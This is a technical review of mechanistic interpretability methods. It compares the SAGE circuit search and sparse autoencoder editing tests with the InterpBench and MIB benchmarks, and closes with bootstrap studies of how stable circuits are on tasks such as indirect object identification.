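Those results come from the preprint of May 2024. A follow-up post, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, reports that gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, worked better for editing than plain SAEs. Top-k SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients, did even better in most cases. In the version published in 2025, Makelov and colleagues call both variants competitive with supervised features. The gap in the preprint was therefore partly due to the limitations of early SAEs.

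### The search, step by step

SAGE replaces the map of the circuit with the following procedure.

1. Choose an attribute and sample 250 pairs of prompts that differ only in its value.
2. Score every edge between heads by attribution patching, using the average of the clean and corrupted gradients, and average each edge's scores over the pairs.
3. Keep the edges with the largest scores: 300 in GPT-2 Small and in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and 1,600 in Gemma-2-2B.
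4. Separate the edges with positive scores from those with negative scores. Patching should raise the logit difference in one group and lower it in the other.
5. In each group, replace what the upstream heads send along the edges with its average, for larger and larger sets of edges, and measure how the logit difference really changes. Keep the set with the largest change.
6. Drop every group whose change is less than 60% of the average change across all groups.

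With three attributes, this produces up to six groups, such as "subject-increase" and "order-reduce". The split by sign is necessary because ablating edges with opposite effects together could leave the logit difference almost unchanged. The paper does not make clear whether the limit of 300 edges applies before or after the split.

Step 5 is a real intervention, so it guards against groups that score high only because of errors in the gradient estimate. It can't recover an edge that the estimate missed. For example, if a later head's softmax is saturated, the edge into its query may score close to zero, and that edge isn't considered again after step 3.

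The filter in step 6 is limited because its cutoff depends on the average change across the groups. Suppose six groups change the logit difference by 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is about 1.67, so the cutoff is 1.0 and the filter removes the last two groups. If every change were a hundred times smaller, the same four groups would pass. At least one group is always at or above the average, so the procedure always returns something, even if the search found nothing meaningful.

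The number of edges to keep is also a judgement. Ignoring positions, a limit of 300 keeps about 1% of the 28,512 head-to-head edges in GPT-2 Small. The same limit keeps more than 10% of them in Pythia-70M, which has six layers of eight heads and so only 15 × 64 × 3 = 2,880 such edges.

### Applying a residual-stream SAE to one head

The search returns edges between heads, whereas most publicly available SAEs take the residual stream as input. Makelov and colleagues needed separate SAEs for four activations at each of 26 heads, or 104 sites for one task in a small model. Venhoff and colleagues reduce the work by examining only the output of the upstream head on each edge and reconstructing that output with the features of an existing residual-stream SAE.

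SAGE uses a method called projection-based reconstruction. First, it runs the SAE on the whole residual stream and lists the active features. It then takes the dot product of each active feature's direction with the head's output and keeps the features whose dot product is at least the average. Finally, it chooses coefficients for these features that bring their weighted sum as close as possible to the head's output.

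The reasoning is that the residual stream is a sum that includes the head's output, so if the head writes something important to the task, an SAE that reconstructs the stream well should have a direction for it. This is plausible, but the SAE is trained to minimise the error on the whole stream, and one head may contribute very little to it.

Makelov and colleagues found a related problem, which they call feature occlusion, in the queries of name mover 10.0. Removing either the IO name or the S name from those queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5, but the vectors for the IO names are slightly longer. SAEs trained on the queries learned features for many individual IO names but few S names. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the IO part of the activations, the SAEs learned features for more S names. An SAE trained on the residual stream has far more competing signals to represent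 than one trained on a single head's queries.

The selection rule can also discard a feature that the SAE has. Suppose a head's output is (3, 1) and two features are active, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot products with the output are 3 and 1, which average 2, so the rule keeps only (1, 0) and the reconstruction is (3, 0). If the second entry encoded the order of the names, the SAE would fail a test of that attribute because of the selection rule.

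The last step favours the SAE because it fits the coefficients to the head's output directly instead of using the ones the SAE computed. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the SAE contains suitable directions, but not that it activates them in the right amounts. Venhoff and colleagues say that their method edits circuits as precisely as earlier methods. They base this on a comparison with the IOI results of Makelov and colleagues, who used different SAEs, names and sites. They did not test it by running head-specific SAEs on the same sites.

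### Sufficiency, necessity and editing

SAGE takes over two tests from Makelov and colleagues. One asks whether the reconstructions contain what the model needs for the task. It uses four average logit differences:

- L_c, from the unmodified model;
- L_m, with the activations in the group replaced by their averages;
- L_s, with the activations replaced by their reconstructions â;
- L_n, with each activation a replaced by ā + (a − â), which removes whatever the dictionary captured and keeps the rest.

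The scores are

sufficiency = |L_s − L_m| / |L_c − L_m| and necessity = 1 − |L_n − L_m| / |L_c − L_m|.

For example, suppose L_c is 3.5 and L_m is 0.5. If the reconstructions give L_s = 3.2, sufficiency is 2.7 / 3 = 0.9. If removing them gives L_n = 0.8, necessity is 1 − 0.3 / 3 = 0.9. Necessity is high because the model then does only slightly better than with average activations.

Because the sufficiency score uses absolute values, it can be high for a bad reconstruction. A reconstruction that made the model strongly prefer the wrong name, with L_s = −2.5, would score |−2.5 − 0.5| / 3 = 1, the same as a perfect one. Makelov and colleagues divide the logit difference after the replacement by the original one, so their score for the same reconstruction would be negative. The absolute values probably don't explain the high scores of the supervised dictionaries, which also pass the editing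 test, but they could inflate a poor SAE's score.

The editing test, which both teams call sparse controllability, uses two prompts that differ in one attribute. The target is the model's answer when all the activations in the group come from the second prompt. With a supervised dictionary, the edit subtracts the vector for the old value and adds the one for the new value. The researchers compute the edited activations at every site beforehand and insert them together. Makelov and colleagues had found that editing one site after another can push the model into unusual states, because earlier edits already affect later sites.

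An SAE's features have no labels that identify which ones to swap, and finding the best set would require trying a huge number of combinations. A greedy search instead tries every exchange of one feature active on the first prompt for one active on the second, and makes the exchange that brings the activation closest to its counterpart on the second prompt. It repeats this for a fixed number of edits. Each edit involves two features, so sixteen edits can alter up to 32, compared with two for the supervised dictionary.

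A dictionary can pass this test without a feature for any single attribute. In the four-row example, an SAE could learn one direction for each row. Replacing (1, 2) with (−1, 2) would then be a perfect one-step edit, although neither vector represents the order or the name alone.

Makelov and colleagues also tested interpretability by measuring how well the prompts that activate a feature match the prompts with a given attribute value. Venhoff and colleagues left this test out because supervised dictionaries pass it by definition, so their experiments do not test whether the SAE features are interpretable.

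### Results on two tasks

On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionaries scored above 0.95 for both sufficiency and necessity, and more than 90% of edits succeeded in every group. Venhoff and colleagues also tested two public SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. The larger one did better, but both fell short of the supervised dictionaries. In the groups for the subject and the order, even 16 edits had little effect on the model's answers. Only the larger SAE made some progress in the group where patching the IO name raises the logit difference.

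These scores come from a narrow set of sentences. The prompts use ten names, and those for training the dictionaries use two templates. If the two names in a prompt always differ, that allows 10 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 360 different prompts, so the 10,000 used for training must be mostly repeats. The test template is new but barely differs from the training templates, replacing "went to the store" with "went to the cafe" and an apple with a cake. Makelov and colleagues used 216 names and held back some of the places and objects as well as a template.

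Venhoff and colleagues then used an induction task, in which the model has to continue a repeated pattern. The prompt starts with a random sequence of tokens and "Mary, John, Mary, John", then repeats the random sequence and ends with "Mary, John,". The right answer is "Mary". In the other order, the pattern is "John, John, Mary, Mary" and the prompt ends with "John, John,", so the answer is again "Mary". The attributes are the two names and the order. To ensure that the models could do the task, the researchers kept only random sequences after which the model predicted repeated tokens well.

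On this task, the supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 for sufficiency and necessity in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and more than 80% of edits succeeded. SAEs with more features generally did better than smaller ones, but again worse than the supervised dictionaries. In Pythia-70M, more edits helped with the name that is the answer, but hardly at all with the other name or the order. In Gemma-2-2B, progress was clearest in the group of edges where patching the answer's name lowers the logit difference. The model gave the target answer in none of the cases without edits and in 40% to 50% after 16 SAE edits.

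Some details of the report are inconsistent. The setup lists tests with 0, 4, 8 and 16 edits, but the results include a test with two edits, in which the larger Gemma SAE succeeded on 25% of examples and the smaller one on about 5%. The setup also lists only one SAE for Pythia-70M, with about 32,000 features, but the results include one with 128,000. These inconsistencies affect the SAE comparisons but not the scores of the supervised dictionaries.

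The percentages for edits need a baseline because, in many groups, copying in the activations from the second prompt leaves the model's answer unchanged, so an edit that does nothing counts as a success. Makelov and colleagues point out this problem for the S name in their own data. In Gemma-2-2B, the answer changed mainly in the group just described, so the result for that group is a more demanding test than an overall figure of 80%.

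The search metric, logit difference, compares only two words, so it can't detect when a third overtakes both. In IOI, the search chose the edges in the subject-increase group because patching them raises "Mary" relative to "John", but editing the subject there often changed the answer to a general word such as "the". Venhoff and colleagues suggest that these edits weaken the signal that inhibits the subject instead of redirecting it.

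### How much of the procedure is automatic

SAGE scores and ranks edges without human judgement, but someone must first define the attributes and their possible values, write templates in which the tokens line up, and choose the two answers for the logit difference. Someone also has to set the number of edges and the 60% cutoff. Venhoff and colleagues nevertheless describe the approach as fully automated and independent of prior knowledge.

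The choice of attributes is the hardest of these to automate, given that a natural-looking alternative worked poorly for Makelov and colleagues. For IOI, SAGE uses the three attributes that Makelov's group had validated with the known circuit. Venhoff and colleagues present induction as a task with an unknown circuit, but they designed the prompts around induction heads, which researchers had already studied for years. So neither experiment tests SAGE on a behaviour whose relevant attributes are unknown.

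The search also leaves out parts of the model. It considers only the last token that carries an attribute and the positions after it. In the IOI templates, that token is the second mention of the subject, so the search can't return the name movers' keys at the earlier names. It doesn't score edges to or from MLP blocks, where a task that depends on recalling facts might have its main cross-sections if Meng and colleagues' account of factual recall is right.

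SAGE selects sites by keeping the edges whose ablation changes the logit difference most, then uses the same metric to measure how well the dictionaries reconstruct what those edges carry. A high score shows that a few labelled vectors capture most of what matters at the selected sites, but the search may have missed other important sites, since missed sites don't affect the score.

The paper does not report how many of the 26 known heads the search finds on IOI, or how edges chosen at random perform on the same tests. Either comparison could have tested the search more directly, although the known IOI circuit is incomplete. The paper relies instead on the agreement between its test scores and the earlier IOI results.

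The evidence on scale is limited too. The largest model in the experiments, Gemma-2-2B, has about 2 billion parameters and was small even for 2024, so the paper's claim that the method scales to frontier models is an extrapolation. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, which is that SAGE can be no better than attribution patching at identifying cross-sections. They expect better discovery methods to improve SAGE, and suggest tasks with more abstract features as a next step.

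### Later work on the same problem

Independent tests of SAGE's search are hard to find. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, cite SAGE in passing but do not need to search for sites. They study SAE features that are active on only one word and its variants, so the word provides the right answer. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE, deleting such features lowered the model's logit for the word significantly more than deleting comparable features did.

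Their results complicate SAGE's comparison of SAEs. On two Gemma models, they matched 627 pairs of features for the same word, with one feature in each pair from the Gemma Scope family of SAEs and the other from the BatchTopK family. Deleting the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers more than deleting its Gemma Scope match. Venhoff and colleagues tested SAEs of different sizes, but only from one family per model, so their finding that larger SAEs do better may not hold when comparing SAEs from different families.

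*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) avoids the projection from the residual stream to heads by using SAE features as the units of the circuit, following the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues. It uses 26 Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, one after each layer, for a total of 425,984 features. Only features whose activation differs between the clean and corrupted prompts can receive a score, which leaves about 10,700 to 31,100 per example. This method shows directly which SAE features matter, but it can't reveal information that the SAEs fail to capture, which a supervised dictionary is meant to find.

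SAEBench is a suite of tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls it the de facto standard but concludes that two of its metrics should not be used at all. *SynthSAEBench* returns to synthetic data with known features, arguing that tests on language models are too noisy to tell better SAE designs from worse ones. Its data are larger and more realistic than those of earlier toy models, but they are still the kind of stand-in that SAGE was meant to replace.

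The most serious challenge to SAGE's SAE results is the lack of a frozen baseline, a comparison with SAEs that are kept partly random during training. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on general text while holding the feature directions, or the patterns that activate them, at or near random values. On a test of editing attributes, these SAEs scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. This is consistent with the results of Makelov and colleagues, whose SAEs trained on web text edited no better than frozen ones. Only their SAEs trained on IOI prompts did much better. SAGE uses only SAEs trained on general text, so without a frozen baseline its experiments can't show whether the limited editing success of those SAEs depends at all on the directions they learned.

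## How do the search methods compare on benchmarks?

Nobody knows the true circuit for a task in an ordinary language model, so researchers can't check a search against the right answer. Circuits found by hand are an uncertain substitute because they can be incomplete, as the IOI circuit is. Some researchers instead score a circuit by how well the model does the task when only that circuit is intact. Others build models around a known circuit.

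### Models with a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 small transformers with known circuits. Of these, 85 are based on transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights. A compiled transformer follows its program exactly, but most of its weights are zero and it has no superposition, so a search method that works on it may fail on a trained model. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow the same circuits. The remaining model follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

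Gupta and colleagues assign each variable in the program to a component of the new transformer. They copy that component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and train the transformer to give the same answer as the program does when the variable's value is copied in the same way. Components with no assigned variable could still affect the output, and these swaps don't test them. They therefore also swap the activations of unassigned components and penalise any change in the answer.

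The 16 main models were trained until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. Mean ablation also affected the output only when applied to components in the circuit. Zero ablation of some other components affected it as well, so the circuits may not be entirely accurate, or zero ablation may just be unreliable.

On these 16 models, ACDC identified circuit edges significantly better than Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although Conmy and colleagues had found little difference between the two on circuits found by hand. EAP-IG's results did not differ significantly from ACDC's, while plain edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly.

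Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on such simple models will not give faithful results on large ones. This may not hold for searches that depend on gradients. Their own data show that the simple models have very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfect scores, and this handicaps such searches. EAP, which depends on gradients, does much better on ordinary language models.

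### What MIB contains

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined both kinds of test in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit localization track compares searches for the edges or components that a model needs for a task. Its causal variable localization track compares methods for finding where, and in which directions, a model holds a named variable. The two tracks share four tasks:

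- **IOI**, with the same kind of sentences as before.
- **Arithmetic**, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?", with numbers of up to two digits.
- **Multiple-choice questions (MCQA)** whose answer is in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered options.
- **The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC)**, a set of grade-school science questions in an easy and a challenge version.

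The models are GPT-2 Small, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit means little if the model can't do the task, so Mueller and colleagues required a minimum accuracy. GPT-2 Small, for example, answers 92% of IOI prompts correctly but only 6% of the multiple-choice questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the cutoff as 75%, but the IOI results include Llama-3.1, which scores 71%. Mueller and colleagues also left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic circuits because these models split numbers into single digits. Eleven combinations of task and model remain.

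Each clean prompt has a fixed corrupted counterpart, so that every method searches for the same difference between prompts. For the multiple-choice tasks, the corrupted prompts change the answer letters or the order of the options.

Researchers search for circuits or features on a training set, tune their methods on a validation set and can check progress on a public test set. For the leaderboard, they upload their circuits or features, and the benchmark's organisers score them on a private test set. The private set for IOI uses names and objects that are not in the public data. The private set for MCQA has only 50 questions, so small differences in scores on that task are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

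### Faithfulness, CPR and CMD

To score a circuit, MIB leaves the circuit intact and gives everything outside it activations from the corrupted prompt. If m is the average logit difference between the clean prompt's answer and the corrupted prompt's answer, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit)).

This is the recovery formula from activation patching, applied to a whole circuit. Researchers also use other definitions of faithfulness, which can give the same circuit a different score.

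A single circuit's score depends on how many edges it keeps, so MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Mueller and colleagues then summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Suppose there were only three sizes:

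| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Averaging the values at the two ends of each interval and multiplying by its width gives

CPR = 0.5 × (0 + 0.8)/2 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65,

CMD = 0.5 × (1 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35.

CPR and CMD add up to 1 here because faithfulness never exceeds 1. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. If the middle value were 1.4 instead of 0.8, CPR would rise to 0.95, while CMD would worsen to 0.45. CPR therefore suits a search for components that help with the task, and CMD suits a search for everything the model does, including what the negative name movers do.

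In both scores, circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges get half the weight, while circuits with up to 1% get about a hundredth. In GPT-2 Small, 1% is about 325 edges, close to the 300 that SAGE keeps. A search could therefore choose those first few hundred edges badly and still get a good CMD.

### Results of the circuit track

The table gives Mueller and colleagues' CMD scores. The learned mask is Uniform Gradient Sampling, by Li and Janson. One version of EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted prompts in the token embeddings, and the other blends them in the activations of each layer. The last row shows how well each method identified the edges of a known IOI circuit, which Mueller and colleagues trained into a model following InterpBench's approach. A dash means they did not run the method, usually because it needed too much time or memory.

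| Task and model | Random | Exact edge patching | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations | Learned mask | Attribution patching of nodes | Information flow routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | 0.37 | 0.75 |
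| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | – | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | – | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | – | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | 0.33 | 0.66 |
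| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | – | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | – | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75, which is what a circuit would score if it had no faithfulness at any size up to 50% of the edges. The gradient methods that score edges do far better. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG on inputs is the best method overall. On CMD, however, its average over the eleven combinations is only slightly better than plain EAP's (0.068 versus 0.075), and EAP would be slightly ahead if IOI in Qwen were excluded.

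The difference is clearer on CPR. For IOI, EAP-IG on inputs has a CPR of 1.85 in GPT-2 Small and 3.20 in Gemma-2, compared with 1.20 and 1.29 for EAP. Values this far above 1 mean that many of the circuits prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does. A method's CPR and CMD may describe different circuits. On IOI in Qwen, EAP has a CPR of 0.26 and a CMD of 0.15, but if both came from the same curve, CMD would be at least 0.74, the gap between CPR and 1. Mueller and colleagues must have selected the edges differently for the two scores.

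Searches that score whole components do much worse than searches that score edges, but part of the gap comes from how MIB measures circuit size. It counts each component as all of its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 Small, a component has about 207 outgoing edges on average, so a circuit limited to 1% of the edges has room for only one or two average components. The poor scores therefore don't show that these methods rank the heads badly. Averaging several gradients improves the scores, for example from 0.38 to 0.27 on IOI in GPT-2 Small.

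Exact patching, which the gradient methods only approximate, had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 Small but did badly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many. On the known circuit it scored 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Too few examples would normally move a score towards 0.5, so the small sample can't be the whole explanation.

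Some methods also rank differently when they are scored against the known circuit. EAP's CMD on IOI in GPT-2 Small is ten times as high, at 0.29, when it replaces activations with averages instead of activations from corrupted prompts. Yet EAP with averages identifies the known circuit's edges slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.73. On the known circuit, information flow routes match EAP-IG on inputs, but they are no better than random on IOI in Gemma and Llama.

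Mueller and colleagues expected corrupted prompts to do best on CMD because the scoring also uses them. A good CMD therefore partly reflects the search and the test using the same intervention. The known circuit points the other way, but it is weak evidence because it is one circuit in one model, and random scores reached 0.44 on it, not the expected 0.5. Differences of a few hundredths on this circuit probably mean little.

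### Finding a named variable

The causal variable track starts from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm, for example, that it carries a one when adding. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry because the units add up to more than 9, while 30 + 47 does not. If certain features of an activation encode whether to carry a one, copying them from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

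For most tasks, Mueller and colleagues search the residual stream at every layer, but only at a few hand-picked token positions. For MCQA, these are the last token and the letter of the right option. They fit features at each layer and position, keep the best position for each layer, and report the average score over layers and the best layer's score. The best layer's score is more useful for locating a cross-section, because a variable doesn't have to be active in every layer.

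Earlier benchmarks compared methods at sites specified in advance. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, and leave its other attributes alone. MIB includes part of RAVEL in this track. CausalGym, by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), tests how well methods find specific linear features in linguistic tasks.

The track compares distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its own directions, with masks that choose among ready-made features. These features are the standard dimensions of the activation (which Mueller and colleagues call neurons), its principal components, or the features of public SAEs. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. The table shows four of the variables, with the average percentage over layers and the best layer in brackets:

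| Features | Answer's place in the list (MCQA, Llama-3.1) | Continent (RAVEL, Gemma-2) | Country (RAVEL, Llama-3.1) | Carried one (Llama-3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (85) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 66 (73) | 66 (71) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 63 (70) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 48 (62) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

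DAS ranked first because it is the only method that uses the hypothesis to construct features. The masks train on the same objective, but they can only switch existing features on or off. If a variable lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), a mask over neurons has to swap both dimensions, including any other information they hold. DAS can learn that direction and swap only the component along it. Mueller and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for methods that learn features without labels.

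SAE features did no better than neurons on average, though they sometimes matched neurons at the best layer. Mueller and colleagues did not test why. Both versions use the same kind of mask, so the cause could be the features themselves, which come from SAEs trained without reference to these variables. It could also be that choosing among so many features is harder, especially on MCQA, which has about 100 examples. The result concerns variables that researchers can already name, but they usually train SAEs when they can't name the variables in advance.

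A low score may also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. All methods did poorly on the variable for the carried 1, and in Gemma-2 they performed at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have this variable, or may represent it nonlinearly.

The IOI experiment covered only the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small and tested which carry the subject's position and which carry its name. The best division into whole heads assigned the position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the name to head 8.10. Using DAS to select directions within the heads reduced the squared error in the predicted logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name.

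### New entries since the first results

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered the circuit track.

*Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid ensemble that averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning run that starts from EAP-IG's scores.

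In *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) keep EAP-IG scoring but change the way they select edges. They recompute the scores on resampled training data and drop edges whose scores don't keep a stable sign. They can also reserve a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and use integer programming instead of adding edges greedily.

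The entry by Brunello and colleagues scores complete paths from the input to the logits.

Arad and colleagues describe notable gains, but the baseline rows in their tables repeat the values from the original MIB paper, which seem to come from the public test set. Mondorf and colleagues give private-set scores for EAP-IG on inputs, which allow a fairer comparison:

| Method | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: MCQA, Qwen | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: MCQA, Qwen |
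|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

The ensemble raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 Small by 29%, with smaller gains in Qwen. None of the entries clearly improved CMD, which was already close to zero. Nikankin and colleagues had reported improvements for almost all models and tasks on the public validation sets, but these improvements do not appear in the three private-set comparisons. Path scoring worked well in GPT-2 Small but badly in Qwen. Arad and colleagues did not compare running times, so the competition does not show whether the ensemble's gains are worth the extra computation.

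In the causal variable track, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS. Both versions of its method raised the average score for the country variable in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%, and the best layer's score from 64% to 78% or 79%. For the carried-one variable, the simpler version did no better than ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method that is flexible enough can find almost any variable, even one that the model doesn't have, and they recommend further checks.

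Papers on new search methods now commonly report MIB scores. *Matryoshka attribution* has released circuits for MIB, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP in place of the gradient in two of MIB's attribution baselines.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) use MIB in *Slaying the Hydra* but argue that its scores are not enough. Their search, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads lower the logit difference most when corrupted together. It can hold some later heads at their clean values during these tests so that backup heads can't compensate. In GPT-2 Small, corrupting the name movers alone has an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. With later heads held at their clean values, the name movers have the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60.

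Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a score called kill, which measures the damage from corrupting only the circuit. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the full model and −1.0 with all heads corrupted. If corrupting only the circuit leaves it at 2.0, kill is (3.0 − 2.0) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.25. The same circuit could still have a faithfulness of 1, because heads outside the circuit can also perform the task. Another score, net, subtracts the average damage to other tasks, and a summary called the circuit recognition score gives more weight to small circuits.

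On MIB's public test set, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat Matryoshka attribution's released circuits on kill, net and CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues devised kill and net themselves, so CMD is the more independent evidence. They don't claim a win on CPR, which gives higher scores to circuits that outperform the full model, as Matryoshka attribution's circuits do on IOI.

### What the scores leave out

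A researcher looking for cross-sections wants to know where the model represents a particular attribute, but a circuit can score well on MIB while leaving out such a place. For example, if two heads redundantly carry the order of the names, a circuit with only one of them can be fully faithful even though the order is also active in the other.

The corrupted prompt can also hide the fact that a circuit is missing components, because patching tests only what differs between the original and corrupted prompts. If the corruption changes the names but not their order, a circuit can leave out every head that tracks the order and still score almost as well.

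An attribute with a small effect on the answer has little influence on the faithfulness score. For example, the outputs of the duplicate-token heads contain the identity of the repeated name, which the rest of the IOI circuit hardly uses. A circuit that lost this information could still have a faithfulness well above 0.9. However, these heads are among the right places to look when testing whether an SAE has features for that name.

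The causal variable track does test methods on named variables, but it involves little searching for the components that carry them. Except in IOI, where the heads are known, methods are tested on the residual stream at a few positions, not on individual heads or edges. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they separated finding components from identifying variables to make evaluation cleaner, and they recommend that future work treat the two together. The InterpBench models would allow a more direct test, because each variable in the program has a known component. But Gupta and colleagues measured how many edges of the whole circuit a search recovers, not which variable each edge carries.

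## Does the same search give the same answer twice?

A benchmark score usually comes from one run of a search on one fixed set of prompts, so it does not show whether a second run would return the same edges. When researchers repeat a search, they often get a different set. A few edges appear in almost every run, but many appear in only some. Anyone who picks cross-sections from a single run risks studying edges that the next run would leave out.

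### The sample of prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a limited sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They repeated searches with EAP and its variants, mainly EAP-IG, on three tasks: IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. The models were GPT-2 Small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

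They imitated new samples with the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Some prompts appear several times, and about 37% of the originals don't appear at all. They ran the whole search on each of 100 sets made this way.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two 20-edge circuits that share 15 edges score 15/25 = 0.6. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of runs with resampled prompts, new sets of prompts of the same kind, or paraphrased prompts.

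| Task and model | Resampled | New sets | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
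| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The average overlap after resampling is 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72% of their edges. The perfect scores for GPT-2 Small mean little, because its agreement circuit has only one edge.

Most of the other circuits are also small, with three to 33 edges. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the index to 5/7, or 0.71. The figures may therefore not apply to a search that keeps 300 edges, as SAGE does.

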